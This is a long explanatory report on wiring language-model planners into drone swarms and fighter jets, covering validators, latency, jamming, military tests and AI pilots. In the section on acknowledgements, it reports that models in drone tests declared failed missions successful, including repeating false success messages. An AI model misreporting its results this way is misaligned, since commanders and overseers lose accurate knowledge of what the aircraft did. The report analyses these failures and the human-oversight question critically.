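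Developers have good reason not to let the language model do this arithmetic. In an early version of UAV-SwarmAgent, the language model wrote its own code for the routes, and one of the models used rescaled the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route. The developers replaced that code with a fixed tool.

In another example, from *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, drones had to collect readings from four ground sensors and start watering a field if the average humidity was 57% or lower, or the temperature was 30°C or higher. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%, although a single line of conventional code would apply the rule correctly every time.

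Fixed tools don't prevent every failure. When the same researchers asked for a star formation of ten simulated drones, software calculated the positions and assigned a drone to each. The routes were deliberately long and likely to cross, to test how well the models avoided collisions. The best of the six models succeeded in only 60% of runs, and two never succeeded.

Larger groups are harder still. In *MultiUAV-Plat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) at a Chinese military university, the National University of Defense Technology, tested language models on 1,500 tasks with 3 to 30 simulated drones. Each drone could detect only what was near it. The best system completed 70% of all tasks but only 56% of those centred on assigning targets. It moved drones the right distance in 99% of checks but photographed the required target in only 52%. The target-assignment tasks also involved finding and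 reaching the targets, so the low scores don't come from assignment alone.

### A valid order for the wrong area

Suppose the model swaps two labels in the rescue example, writing "area 2" where the commander said "area 1" and vice versa. Area 2 then gets the 15-minute search, and area 1 gets a three-minute pass. The allocation stays the same because the flight times have not changed.

Each drone has 30 minutes of battery. Drone A needs 25 minutes for area 2 (5 flying out, 15 searching and 5 flying back), and drone B needs 13 minutes for area 1 (5 out, 3 searching and 5 back). Both have enough battery and both areas are inside the boundary, so the validator passes the orders. B flies over the area where the witness saw the walker, turns back after three minutes and lands with more than half its battery left.

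The same validator would catch other mistakes. If the model generated an order for a 25-minute search of area 1, B would need 35 minutes, and the software would reject it. It would also reject a search area across the boundary. Someone could write rules against both orders before the flight. Such rules would not catch the swapped labels, because the commander could have wanted a long search of area 2 on another day.

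Stricter limits would help only if they included the area the commander actually chose. The commander could tap that area on a map, which would send the coordinates straight to the software without the model having to copy the label. Krishnan and Ting's design combines taps with spoken requests in this way, at least for choosing the drones. UAV-SwarmAgent instead shows the planned search points on a map before launch so that a person can notice a mistake, but its developers have not tested whether operators do.

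### When "accepted" does not mean "done"

After the final check, the server turns the command into a MAVLink message for one drone. The drone acknowledges the message and sends back its position, battery level and other data. The two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, use the MAVLink standard, so one server can command many makes of drone. MAVLink doesn't work with drones that use a manufacturer's own system, such as those of the Chinese company DJI. In the main tests, a typical tool call took about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds from request to result.

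An acknowledgement means that the drone has accepted a command, not that it has completed it. Treating acceptance as completion caused the largest group of failures in Ramos Silva and Burke's tests. In 20 trials, a model ordered a movement, received a success message and gave the next command before the drone had arrived. Each time, it then reported the mission as a success.

Across simulated and real flights, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed, and the models reported about half of those failures as successes. In 30 cases, they repeated a false success message from the researchers' own server. In one case, though, a model declared its mission complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from the launch point.

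Such errors add up when a planner continues to give orders during a flight. If the software wrongly records that drone B has finished searching area 1, it may send B elsewhere and report to the commander that the area is clear. The remedy is to judge completion from the drone's position and sensor data, as the researchers did when scoring the trials.

A common message standard doesn't remove all the differences between autopilots. When the drone had to store a mission and then fly it by itself, five of the eleven models succeeded every time with ArduPilot. With PX4, only three did, and another three failed every time.

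### The software on the aircraft

Onboard software flies each drone to its assigned destination. In UAV-SwarmAgent, a small AI model checks an image for objects every 16 metres, or about every 2.7 seconds at the drone's cruising speed. The model outputs only the probability that the image contains, for instance, flames or smoke. If the probability is above a set threshold, the image goes to the operator.

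This step also introduced errors. A typical mission produced 37 reported images, and the median share that showed the incident ranged from 57% for wildfires to 95% for oil spills. The swarm failed to find the incident in 11 missions. Better planning could have prevented only the five failures in which the planner had not sent a drone near enough. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the recognition model did not report it.

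The last layer is the flight controller, which keeps the drone stable. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows a series of feedback loops, each passing its result to the next. An outer loop compares the drone's position with the desired one, and inner loops correct its tilt and rotation by changing the motor speeds. According to one reply in *What is the EKF3 publishing frequency and PIDs loops frequency*, a discussion on ArduPilot's forum, almost all of ArduPilot's loops run 400 times a second on multirotor drones, which leaves 2.5 milliseconds for each correction.

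No language model in the tests was remotely that fast, and none had to be. While a model takes one second to reply, the controller makes 400 corrections without it. (Researchers have also trained AI to fly aircraft directly, including jets, but this is separate from using a language model as a planner.)

### Time and computing power

The median exchange with the model took 0.65 to 3.05 seconds in the main tests, depending on which model was used. That is fast enough to choose a search area but often too slow to react to something in the drone's path. On the real aircraft, the shortest time for a decision and an action was about 1.9 seconds with ArduPilot and 4.6 seconds with PX4. At 6 metres a second, UAV-SwarmAgent's cruising speed, a drone would travel about 11 metres in 1.9 seconds and 28 metres in 4.6 seconds.

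The models also had no clock. Ramos Silva and Burke asked them to hold a drone still for about ten seconds, and only 26 of 110 simulated flights came within two seconds of that. The median hold was 8.3 seconds, but individual holds ranged from 1 to 27 seconds. During a real flight, a slower reasoning model sent a correct order to move just as the drone was landing by itself because of a technical fault. The two events were 0.67 seconds apart, and the order came too late. Conventional software is therefore safer for any task with a deadline.

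Running the model on the drone would shorten the distance each message travels, but small aircraft have little power to spare. Ramos Silva and Burke cite another team's onboard system, which drew up to 220 watts. It ran a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and produced five or six tokens, or short pieces of text, a second. At that speed, a 50-token command would take eight to ten seconds to write.

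Smaller models need less power but have not been good enough. Ramos Silva and Burke tested several with 4 to 8 billion parameters on a laptop, with median times of 14.5 to 35.3 seconds per exchange. The two that ran through the whole set of missions passed only a basic flight and the geofence test, and both failed the same six longer missions. Krishnan and Ting suggest using a small model on the operator's phone for simple commands and a large model in a data centre for complicated ones. This keeps the drone light, but the best planning then depends on a good connection.

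### Bandwidth, jamming and lost links

Commands need very little bandwidth. A message sending a drone to a point takes a few dozen bytes, whereas live video can require several million bits a second from every drone. Software on board that recognises objects reduces the load because the drone can send only selected images and their coordinates. But the commander then depends on the software's selection and can't see what it missed.

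Jamming affects the radio link and satellite navigation. Krishnan and Ting report that in Ukraine it routinely forces operators back to manual flight or camera guidance. In their design, operators can switch off the AI and place waypoints by hand. That would help if the connection to the data centre failed, but not if the enemy jammed the radio between the operator and the drone, because manual commands need the same link.

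One of Ramos Silva and Burke's drones could hold its position without satellite navigation, using a laser sensor and a camera that tracked the ground. It flew inside a 10-foot indoor cage. Small errors in such position estimates add up over longer distances, an effect the researchers did not test.

The effect of a failed link depends on which link fails. If the drone's autopilot has stored the mission, it can carry on without the planner. In one simulated survey, researchers shut down the controlling program partway through. The drone reached four more points on its route while nothing was connected to the server, then completed the mission. A longer flight of almost 38 minutes also continued through a four-minute disconnection, although a fixed script, not a language model, had started it. When language models supervised a similar survey, only three of nine attempts succeeded.

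The radio link to the drone stayed up in those tests. If the link fails, the drone follows a rule set before take-off, such as hovering, landing, returning to the launch point or carrying on. Hovering drains the battery, landing may mean losing the drone, and returning works only if the drone can determine its position. In the rescue example, if B loses contact on its way to area 1 and turns back, nobody searches that area until the software sends another drone. If B carries on, it finishes its task, but the commander can no longer correct the swapped labels.

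A lost link removes the officer's veto at degree 3 and also cuts the drone off from a planner on the ground, so the drone can only follow its last orders. To make new plans without contact, as degree 4 might require, it would need a planner on board, and the models small enough to fit there have done worst.

### Which degrees of connection already work

Degree 1 (advice) needs no new link to the aircraft. Most of the engineering for degree 2 is done, at least for small groups of unarmed drones. A model can translate an approved request into tasks, software can check and allocate them, and standard messages can carry them to the aircraft. Making sure that the translation matches what the commander meant is still an unsolved problem.

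Degree 3 works in demonstrations but is not yet dependable. With ArduPilot in simulation, eight of the eleven models completed at least 90% of the simpler missions. On real drones, 25 of 27 scored trials succeeded, but the flights were short and took place in a netted cage with a safety pilot supervising. In one task, models from five companies each had to pick a direction at random, fly one metre that way and land, and all five eventually succeeded on both drones. Ramos Silva and Burke list coordinating a swarm as future work. The systems that handled several drones ran in simulation, and UAV-SwarmAgent's simulation left out wind, batteries and obstacles.

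Software can already run at degree 4 in a simulator. Nobody intervened during the missions in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*. Its failures matter for the same reason, because no one was there to land the drones that a model had left in the air. None of these civilian projects has shown a language model reliably replanning for a real swarm without supervision, let alone under jamming or against an opponent trying to deceive it.

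Better models will probably narrow the gap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same simple control loop completed 31% of tasks with one model and 64% with a stronger one. A stronger model should also swap labels less often, but the validator will still pass any order with swapped labels.

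## What have drone demonstrations and wartime systems shown?

Military tests in 2026 went further than the civilian experiments because some of the drones carried explosives. An American startup demonstrated a strike in which a large AI model planned the mission and smaller models on the vehicles carried it out. The Pentagon attacked mock tanks with a swarm of four drones and ran a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's words into orders for a fleet. Drones now carry out most strikes in Ukraine. Both armies there depend on software to share information and track drones, but people still fly most attack drones one at a time.

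### The Scout AI test

In early 2026 Wired reported on a test in central California by Scout AI, which Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in 2024. The company's orchestrator, Fury, uses the same kind of model as a chatbot, retrained to plan missions and interpret sensor data. Jacobs summarised Wired's account in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*.

An operator typed a command into Fury. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and on the drones. These smaller models then commanded the software that drives and flies the machines. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which flew towards their target, a truck. The software cleared one drone to detonate its explosive charge on impact. According to Jacobs, nobody intervened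 while this happened.

Scout AI's small models may have been good enough because the large model had already split up the mission, leaving them a narrower job. The small models that Ramos Silva and Burke tested failed when they had to run long missions alone.

In its own announcement, Scout AI (2026) wrote that Fury submitted its plan to the commander and waited for approval before anything moved, a step missing from Jacobs's summary. Fury then generated instructions in the format of each vehicle's own software, so the flight controllers needed no changes. When one drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and set the order of the next actions while a person supervised. The mission ended with a damage assessment.

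The test therefore covers more than one degree of connection. The opening plan was degree 2, because the commander had to approve it. After that, Fury apparently changed the drones' tasks without further approval, which is degree 3 if the supervisor could stop it and degree 4 if not. Scout AI describes the supervisor as "in the loop", but someone who only watches the later steps is usually called "on the loop".

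US policy also distinguishes between approving an attack on one particular truck and approving an attack on any truck in the area, since the second order would leave the selection to the software. On a test ground with a single truck, a successful strike would look the same under either order, so it can't show whether the system would attack only the approved truck if others were present.

One strike also cannot show how reliable the system is, because a system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. To be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of missions, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row, and the result would apply only to similar conditions. Scout AI did not report how many attempts it made or how many failed. It said that Fury could work with poor communications, but did not describe any jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles in the test.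 It also did not report whether the supervisor ever tried to call off a strike, which is the most important thing to test at degree 3.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, supported this kind of experiment as necessary for the United States to stay competitive, but pointed out that it is difficult to verify that such models are reliable and secure. Otis said that Fury was designed to operate within defined rules of engagement. Adcock's company estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before it would be ready to deploy.

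### Four drones and three mock tanks

A few weeks earlier, on 8 January 2026, the Pentagon had carried out its own strike as part of a programme called Swarm Forge. At Camp Blanding in Florida, a lead drone and three attack drones hit three mock tanks almost simultaneously. Officials called this the first "kinetic" drone swarm on American soil, meaning the first to strike targets physically.

The available accounts differ on who chose the tanks. A narrator in the Pentagon's video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* reports that Auterion, the contractor whose software coordinated the drones, said a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. Both may be right if the lead drone only had to locate targets the operator had already chosen. In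 that case, the test showed that software could coordinate an attack on targets chosen by a person, a much more limited capability than choosing the targets itself. Neither account mentions a language model.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026) describes the more ambitious requirements that the Pentagon gave companies in the spring for a test in June. Each swarm had to operate at least four drones at once, and the drones and software had to come from several manufacturers. Officials wanted the drones to complete whole missions autonomously, including missions to find and attack targets, and to keep working under jamming. The Pentagon admitted in the same document that it lacked the inventory and doctrine to use large numbers of cheap, coordinated robots.

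The Pentagon asked for "minimal operator intervention" in controlling the swarm but also for "meaningful human command". A company could meet both demands by having a person choose the targets before launch and leaving the flying to software, as Auterion said it did in Florida. But the Pentagon also wanted "in-field learning", which makes this harder because it would adjust confidence thresholds and types of target during a mission.

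A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence score at which recognition software counts an object as a target. Suppose a commander approves an attack on tanks that the software recognises with at least 90% confidence. If the threshold drops to 60% during the flight, the software will recognise more partly hidden tanks, but it will probably also mistake more tractors for tanks. The commander's approval then covers objects it did not cover at take-off, although nobody has changed the order.

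The Pentagon later picked 25 companies for an event called Crucible 2, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published how well they did.

### The $100 million orchestrator contest

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge is closer to the idea of a planner that commands drones. The Defense Innovation Unit announced it on 13 January 2026 and gave companies until 25 January to enter. It divided the contest into "sprints" of increasing difficulty. Companies could join only before the first sprint, and any that failed a sprint had to leave. Those that did well could move straight to follow-on contracts, so the contest could also lead to large-scale purchases of the software.

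The schedule gave companies only ten days after their selection to be ready for testing and spread the remaining sprints over the following six months. Breaking Defense expected voice control to be the hardest part, because software still handles speech less well than text and battlefields are loud. Voice control is attractive because soldiers could give orders without taking their hands off a weapon or their eyes off their surroundings.

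The sample commands in the guidance for companies show how much the software may have to decide. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", calls for a diagonal line and leaves little room for interpretation. Another tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for more tasks "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Software or a person has to decide what counts as a threat and whether it has crossed the line. The order also doesn't specify what the vehicles should do if it has.

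Suppose a tractor crosses Line Bravo at night. A language model that only translates would already have turned the condition into a machine-readable rule, and other software or a person would decide whether the tractor meets it. A model that controls the vehicles would decide that itself and choose the response.

Manson reported in February, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, that the prospect of putting chatbots into weapons platforms had alarmed even some defence officials. Her anonymous sources thought it important to limit generative AI to translation and not let it control how the drones behave. Several worried about a system that turned speech into operational decisions with no human in the loop. OpenAI accepted a similar limit on its part in the contest, and Google withdrew after its entry had advanced (Bloomberg, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone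 Swarm Contest After Advancing*, 2026).

The contest as a whole had a wider scope. According to Manson, it had five phases, starting with software alone and moving on to real vehicles. Later phases called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* interprets these phrases as target acquisition and engagement. That is plausible, since a Pentagon official had said the software would directly affect the vehicles' lethality. But the wording is vague, because drones can share what they know about a target without choosing it, and "termination" might only mean the end of a mission. Even if the last phase includes an attack, a person might still have to approve it.

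The guidance also required the orchestrator to handle connection interruptions, and suggested that it might eventually have to run without access to the cloud. The orchestrator had to give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles were doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". Without that picture, an officer at degree 3 might keep trusting a stop button after the link had failed.

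The contest was still running in autumn, after its planned six months had ended. On 19 November the Pentagon said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). It named no winners and gave no figures on how often the software had carried out an order as intended.

It did explain that evaluators tested the entries live and considered whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could handle different kinds of vehicle, as summarised in ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*. A lower workload is a useful goal, but it isn't evidence of good decisions. An orchestrator can put fewer questions to its operator by interpreting orders more accurately or by guessing more often. The results will help assess direct connection only if they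 include how often the software misinterpreted an order and whether the operator noticed.

### The software that runs the drone war in Ukraine

Software can do three different jobs in a drone attack. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films what looks like a gun at the edge of a wood. One program marks the gun on a map that every nearby unit can see. Another gives the task to the closest available drone crew. A third identifies the object as an enemy gun and orders an attack. An army can use the first two programs for years without the third.

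Ukraine's Delta system mainly does the first job, along with some of the coordination that the second requires. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says it began in 2016 as a digital map, which volunteers drew up to help soldiers in the Donbas see what was in front of them. Its developers later added live video with AI analysis, secure messages, identification of friendly forces, and a way to keep drones out of each other's path. It now combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors, allied intelligence and civilians who send in sightings through a chatbot. Ukraine has about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands every month, too many to manage without a common system.

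US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told senators that Delta connects every drone, sensor and shooting platform in one network. According to CSIS, though, a commander still decides whether to attack in a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike, which also needs a pilot for each drone, someone to watch the sensor feeds, and an engineer to prepare the payload. One small attack drone therefore takes three to six people. Delta may influence the commander's decision through what it shows on the map, but for strikes of this kind it is closest to degree 1.

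Russia is urgently building Svod, its equivalent of Ukraine's Delta, which Russian military theorists have repeatedly named as a Ukrainian advantage. Russian drone units also use Glaz/Groza, a set of tools that civilians developed in response to demand from the front. Russia has effectively shelved a much older and more ambitious command system in favour of these simpler tools. CSIS does not report that Svod or Glaz/Groza chooses targets without a person.

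CSIS predicts that programs that direct drones will eventually run the whole kill chain, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon, and argues that US policy should treat software that can do this as an autonomous weapon. The forecast is reasonable, but Delta has shown only that soldiers fight better with a shared map and fewer collisions between their own drones, not that letting software choose the weapon would work. An incorrect marker on Delta's map can mislead every unit that sees it, but a commander can still question it before an attack.

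Maven and Delta each already provide part of a direct connection. Maven suggests targets, but CSIS points out that it was not designed to plan missions, keep aircraft apart and coordinate thousands of uncrewed vehicles in real time. Delta comes closer to such coordination, but people still decide whether to attack. A military that combined the two functions and removed the commander's approval would have built a direct connection, even if neither program could carry out a strike by itself.

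### Russia's V2U

Software on the drone itself can also choose targets. CSIS calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous" and considers it the closest anyone has come to a drone that works without an operator from start to finish. Such a drone would receive a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, identify the target and decide how to strike it.

CSIS is inconsistent about whether Russia has reached this point. It writes that nobody has fielded true autonomy of this kind, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements could be true if the V2U can find and attack a target after launch but people still plan most of its mission. CSIS doesn't offer that explanation, though, and it doesn't report how many V2U drones Russia has used, what they hit or how often they attacked the wrong thing. The V2U is a reason to take autonomous attack seriously,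 but without that information it isn't yet evidence that such attacks work well.

Onboard autonomy is also a different technology from a planner. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine, and neither needs a language model. But the two technologies could be combined. If a planner sent an ordinary drone to the wrong wood, the drone's pilot might see that there was nothing to attack and turn back. A drone that chose its own targets might instead attack whatever looked most like a tank, adding its own mistake to the planner's with no pilot to catch either one.

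### How much swarming there is in combat

Most of what people call a swarm today is one person controlling many drones. Robert Tollast calls this "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary for RUSI, the British defence research institute. In his stricter sense, a swarm is a group of drones that react to new situations collectively and without instructions. A Ukrainian specialist described the combat swarm to him as "the holy grail". Tollast reports that swarms have appeared to some extent in live-fire trials, but not on any meaningful scale on the battlefield in Ukraine.

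The number of drones in a demonstration is a poor guide to how well they coordinate:

| Year | Event | Number of drones | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Experiments at MIT | A few | Weeks of planning, with a computer on the ground feeding data to the drones |
| 2015 | Naval Postgraduate School trial | 50 | Control from one ground station |
| 2016 | Perdix demonstration | 100 | Launch from the air by an F-18 |
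| 2025 | Operation Spiderweb | 117 | Ukrainian strike on Russian bombers by partly autonomous drones |
| 2026 | Swarm Forge trial | 4 | A lead drone and three attackers against mock tanks |

Spiderweb is the largest combat operation in the table, and its drones used autopilot software and machine vision. Tollast calls it "swarm-like" and sees it as a sign of the technology's potential. The operation does not show that its 117 drones divided targets among themselves or changed a plan together. Some earlier American trials were also less advanced than they looked. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026), one Navy trial used about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres, and another relied on choreographed movements.

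In October 2025, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukrainian cities, by CSIS's count. Tollast cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones have been less efficient than smaller ones because Russia lacked good software for planning them. He thinks one operator with a planning app could direct dozens of long-range drones and prepare a large attack much faster. A language model might help with the planning, but the drones would not need to make collective decisions during the flight.

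Some useful reactions would also be possible at degree 2. Tollast considers it fairly easy to make a group of drones change route or return when they meet jamming. Engineers can write and test such a rule in advance, whereas a planner that invents a new response during an attack is much harder to test. An army could therefore gain a good deal from coordinated drones without going beyond degree 2.

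Communications have been one of the main obstacles to larger drone operations. Drones that transmit close together can disrupt each other's signals, although better software has reduced this problem. High-definition video can suddenly deteriorate after a few kilometres, so some missions need another drone or a ground vehicle to relay it. Someone also has to check what an attack hit, ideally using good video. These limits affect human supervision more than flying, because a drone can continue on a stored route when the picture is too poor for a person to judge the target.

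Tollast warns that the lack of swarms in combat does not prove they have no value. He notes that a 2007 study predicted one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, while 100 are possible today. He is arguing for Britain to buy and test more drones, and his figure of 100 describes what the technology can do, not what an operator has managed in combat. But he is right that the technology has repeatedly exceeded confident predictions about its limits.

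The shortage of people gives armies a strong reason to keep trying. If each small attack drone needed three to six people, an attack with 100 drones would take 300 to 600 people. An orchestrator that let one operator direct all 100 drones would free almost all of them for other work.

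## Could the same planner command fighter jets?

A language model could give a fighter jet its mission but could not fly it. The AI that flies combat aircraft is a different kind of software, which learns rapid manoeuvres in a simulator and does not accept instructions in plain English. The US Air Force's new uncrewed jets accept broad instructions, which a planner could in principle send, but in the Air Force's accounts of its latest tests, human pilots and operators sent them.

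### How an AI pilot differs from a language model

An AI pilot usually learns by reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method that COA-GPT was tested against. The software flies a simulated aircraft many times and receives a score, which might rise when it hits an opponent and fall when it crashes. Training gradually makes the actions that raise the score more likely, and produces a compact program that turns sensor readings into flying commands.

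In *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, the AI chooses at each step how much to change heading (up to 45 degrees), altitude (up to 80 metres) and speed (up to 80 metres a second), and whether to fire. With 15 settings for heading, 15 for altitude, nine for speed and the choice to fire or not, there are 4,050 possible commands, such as turning 45 degrees, staying level, speeding up by 20 metres a second and holding fire. A separate flight controller then carries out the manoeuvre. Under the default settings, the AI learns when to fire, but conventional code picks the target and the weapon.

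AI pilots also react much faster than language models. *Agentic AI Networking for Heterogeneous Unmanned Aerial Systems in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) gives decision times of about 100 milliseconds to several seconds for language models, and microseconds to milliseconds for reinforcement-learning agents. Those agents manage radio networks for drones, but much of the gap comes from the size of the models, which would matter in a cockpit too. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 300 metres a second, close by 600 metres every second. In Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests, a typical exchange with a language model took 0.65 to 3.05 seconds. The jets would close by roughly 400 to 1,800 metres in that time, compared with less than a metre in one millisecond.

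To give an AI pilot a new goal, developers have to change its scoring and train it again, whereas a language model needs only a new sentence. Researchers have therefore combined the two. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 directs two characters in a computer game but never steers or aims. It reads a summary of each character's situation, which gives health as high, medium or low, and assigns the character one of four skills: navigating, fighting, securing an area or retreating. Each skill is a separate reinforcement-learning program that trained for 10 million steps.

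A planner could sit above an AI pilot in the same way. If the planner chose the wrong skill, the AI pilot would carry it out just as competently. The planner need not be a language model. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses another reinforcement-learning program, which picks one of three trained behaviours based on the two closest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft.

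### Limits on what the AI pilot can do

Engineers can place a safety filter between the AI pilot and the aircraft, with roughly the same role as a validator for a drone. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes one design. The filter keeps calculating where the aircraft would go if a simple backup controller took over. It leaves the AI pilot's commands unchanged as long as that path leads to safety without crossing a limit, and alters them when the margin runs out. The researchers tested this in a simulation of an F-16 flown by a neural network.

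A jet needs such a calculation because, unlike a small quadcopter, it can't stop and hover at a boundary. At 250 metres a second, a level turn at five times the force of gravity has a radius of about 1.3 kilometres, so a filter that intervened only when the jet was one kilometre from the boundary would be too late.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a related filter passed all 14 test points in September 2024 flight tests on a modified F-16, including attempts by the pilot to break the limits it enforced. A human was flying, so the result supports the filter but not any particular AI pilot. A filter of this kind also cannot tell whether the jet is chasing the right aircraft.

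### Air Combat Evolution and the X-62A

That F-16 was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat test aircraft that an AI can fly. It is known largely for its role in Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began in 2019. ACE used dogfighting to test whether pilots could trust AI in combat. In its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI pilots flew simulated F-16s against one another, and the winner then beat an experienced human pilot in a simulator, according to DARPA (2023).

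In April 2024, DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced that AI had flown the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16 within visual range. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that there were 21 test flights and that the dogfights included nose-to-nose encounters. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI, but the U.S. Air Force said they never had to during the dogfights. The result was important because the Air Force had long kept the technology out of aircraft, considering it too risky and lacking in independent control.

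Officials would not publish how often the AI won, citing national security, and said only that it had performed well in general, Breaking Defense reported. The flights are good evidence that an AI can manoeuvre a fighter close to another aircraft without the safety pilot stepping in, but outsiders can't tell whether it fights better than a person. The published victory over a human took place in a simulator.

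Dogfighting was also a narrow test. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the X-62A for its lack of real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air combat. The Air Force has since addressed the lack of sensors. In April 2026, an AI used live data from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A towards another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the AI made 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

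In earlier tests, people locked onto the target while the AI flew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* reports that this time the AI did both, so it handled an earlier step of the kill chain as well as the chase. Kohler's account does not mention jamming or an opponent that tried to escape.

The work has spread beyond a single test aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a new autonomy kit. The kit left the jet's core software unchanged, and a pilot in the cockpit could switch between human and AI control. Brig. Gen. James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform in war and how far people could trust it.

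### Centaur on the Gripen E

Centaur, an AI pilot made by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E three times between 28 May and 3 June 2025. The Gripen E is a frontline type of fighter made by the Swedish company Saab. Centaur learned through reinforcement learning, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. On the third flight, it faced a human-piloted Gripen D beyond visual range. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the targeting data and that the weapons were simulated.

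Accounts differ on Centaur's role in firing. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* reports that Centaur issued "fire commands", while Saab (2025) says it "cued the pilot to fire". Saab's wording leaves the decision with the pilot, as does TWZ's description. Even so, a pilot who has let the software fly the approach and determine the timing may have only seconds to reject the cue.

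### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Centaur and the X-62A's AI flew jets with people on board, but the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters such as the F-35. General Atomics builds the YFQ-42A and Anduril builds the YFQ-44A. Both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 of the aircraft ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 eventually.

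Their design separates the flight control system, which keeps the jet in the air, from the mission autonomy software, which works out how to carry out a task. A government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, defines how mission software exchanges data with the aircraft. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that General Atomics used the standard in a test to connect mission software from another company, Collins Aerospace, to the YFQ-42A. An operator on the ground switched on the autonomy and sent the jet mission-level commands during a flight of more than four hours.

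In a 2025 test described by GA-ASI, the General Atomics division that makes the YFQ-42A, an older drone switched between two companies' AI pilots in the air. The mission software is separate from the software that keeps the jet flying, so the Air Force can replace it without rebuilding the flight software. A mistake in the mission software also need not crash the aircraft, though it could still send a stable aircraft to the wrong place.

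In October 2026, an F-22 pilot gave an uncrewed YFQ-44A broad tactical instructions from the cockpit, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. A planner would have to direct many aircraft this way.

Both jets have now fired a missile. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120, an air-to-air missile, at a simulated target in July. The YFQ-42A fired its missile from an internal bay in November. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) notes that carrying weapons internally helps an aircraft stay hidden from radar. Both targets existed only as data, so neither launch tested whether the software could recognise a real enemy aircraft.

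The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. It also quotes Gen. Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that the aircraft can run the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks one aircraft as the target and the software handles the steps of the launch. But "parameters" could also mean an area and a type of target, which would leave more of the choice to the software. The Air Force does not specify in the release which it means.

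Both jets were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December. According to SlashGear's *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles*, the exercise is meant less to prove that the technology works than to test whether human pilots trust it in the air.

### Anduril's "Mustang" demonstration

Wired reported in late 2025 that Anduril had used a language model in a demonstration to relay the spoken order "Mustang intercept" to a group of jet aircraft with the call sign Mustang. The jets faced a simulated opponent and carried virtual missiles. Two other outlets had watched what seems to be the same demonstration in west Texas on 10 September 2024, and their accounts show that the voice software had little to decide.

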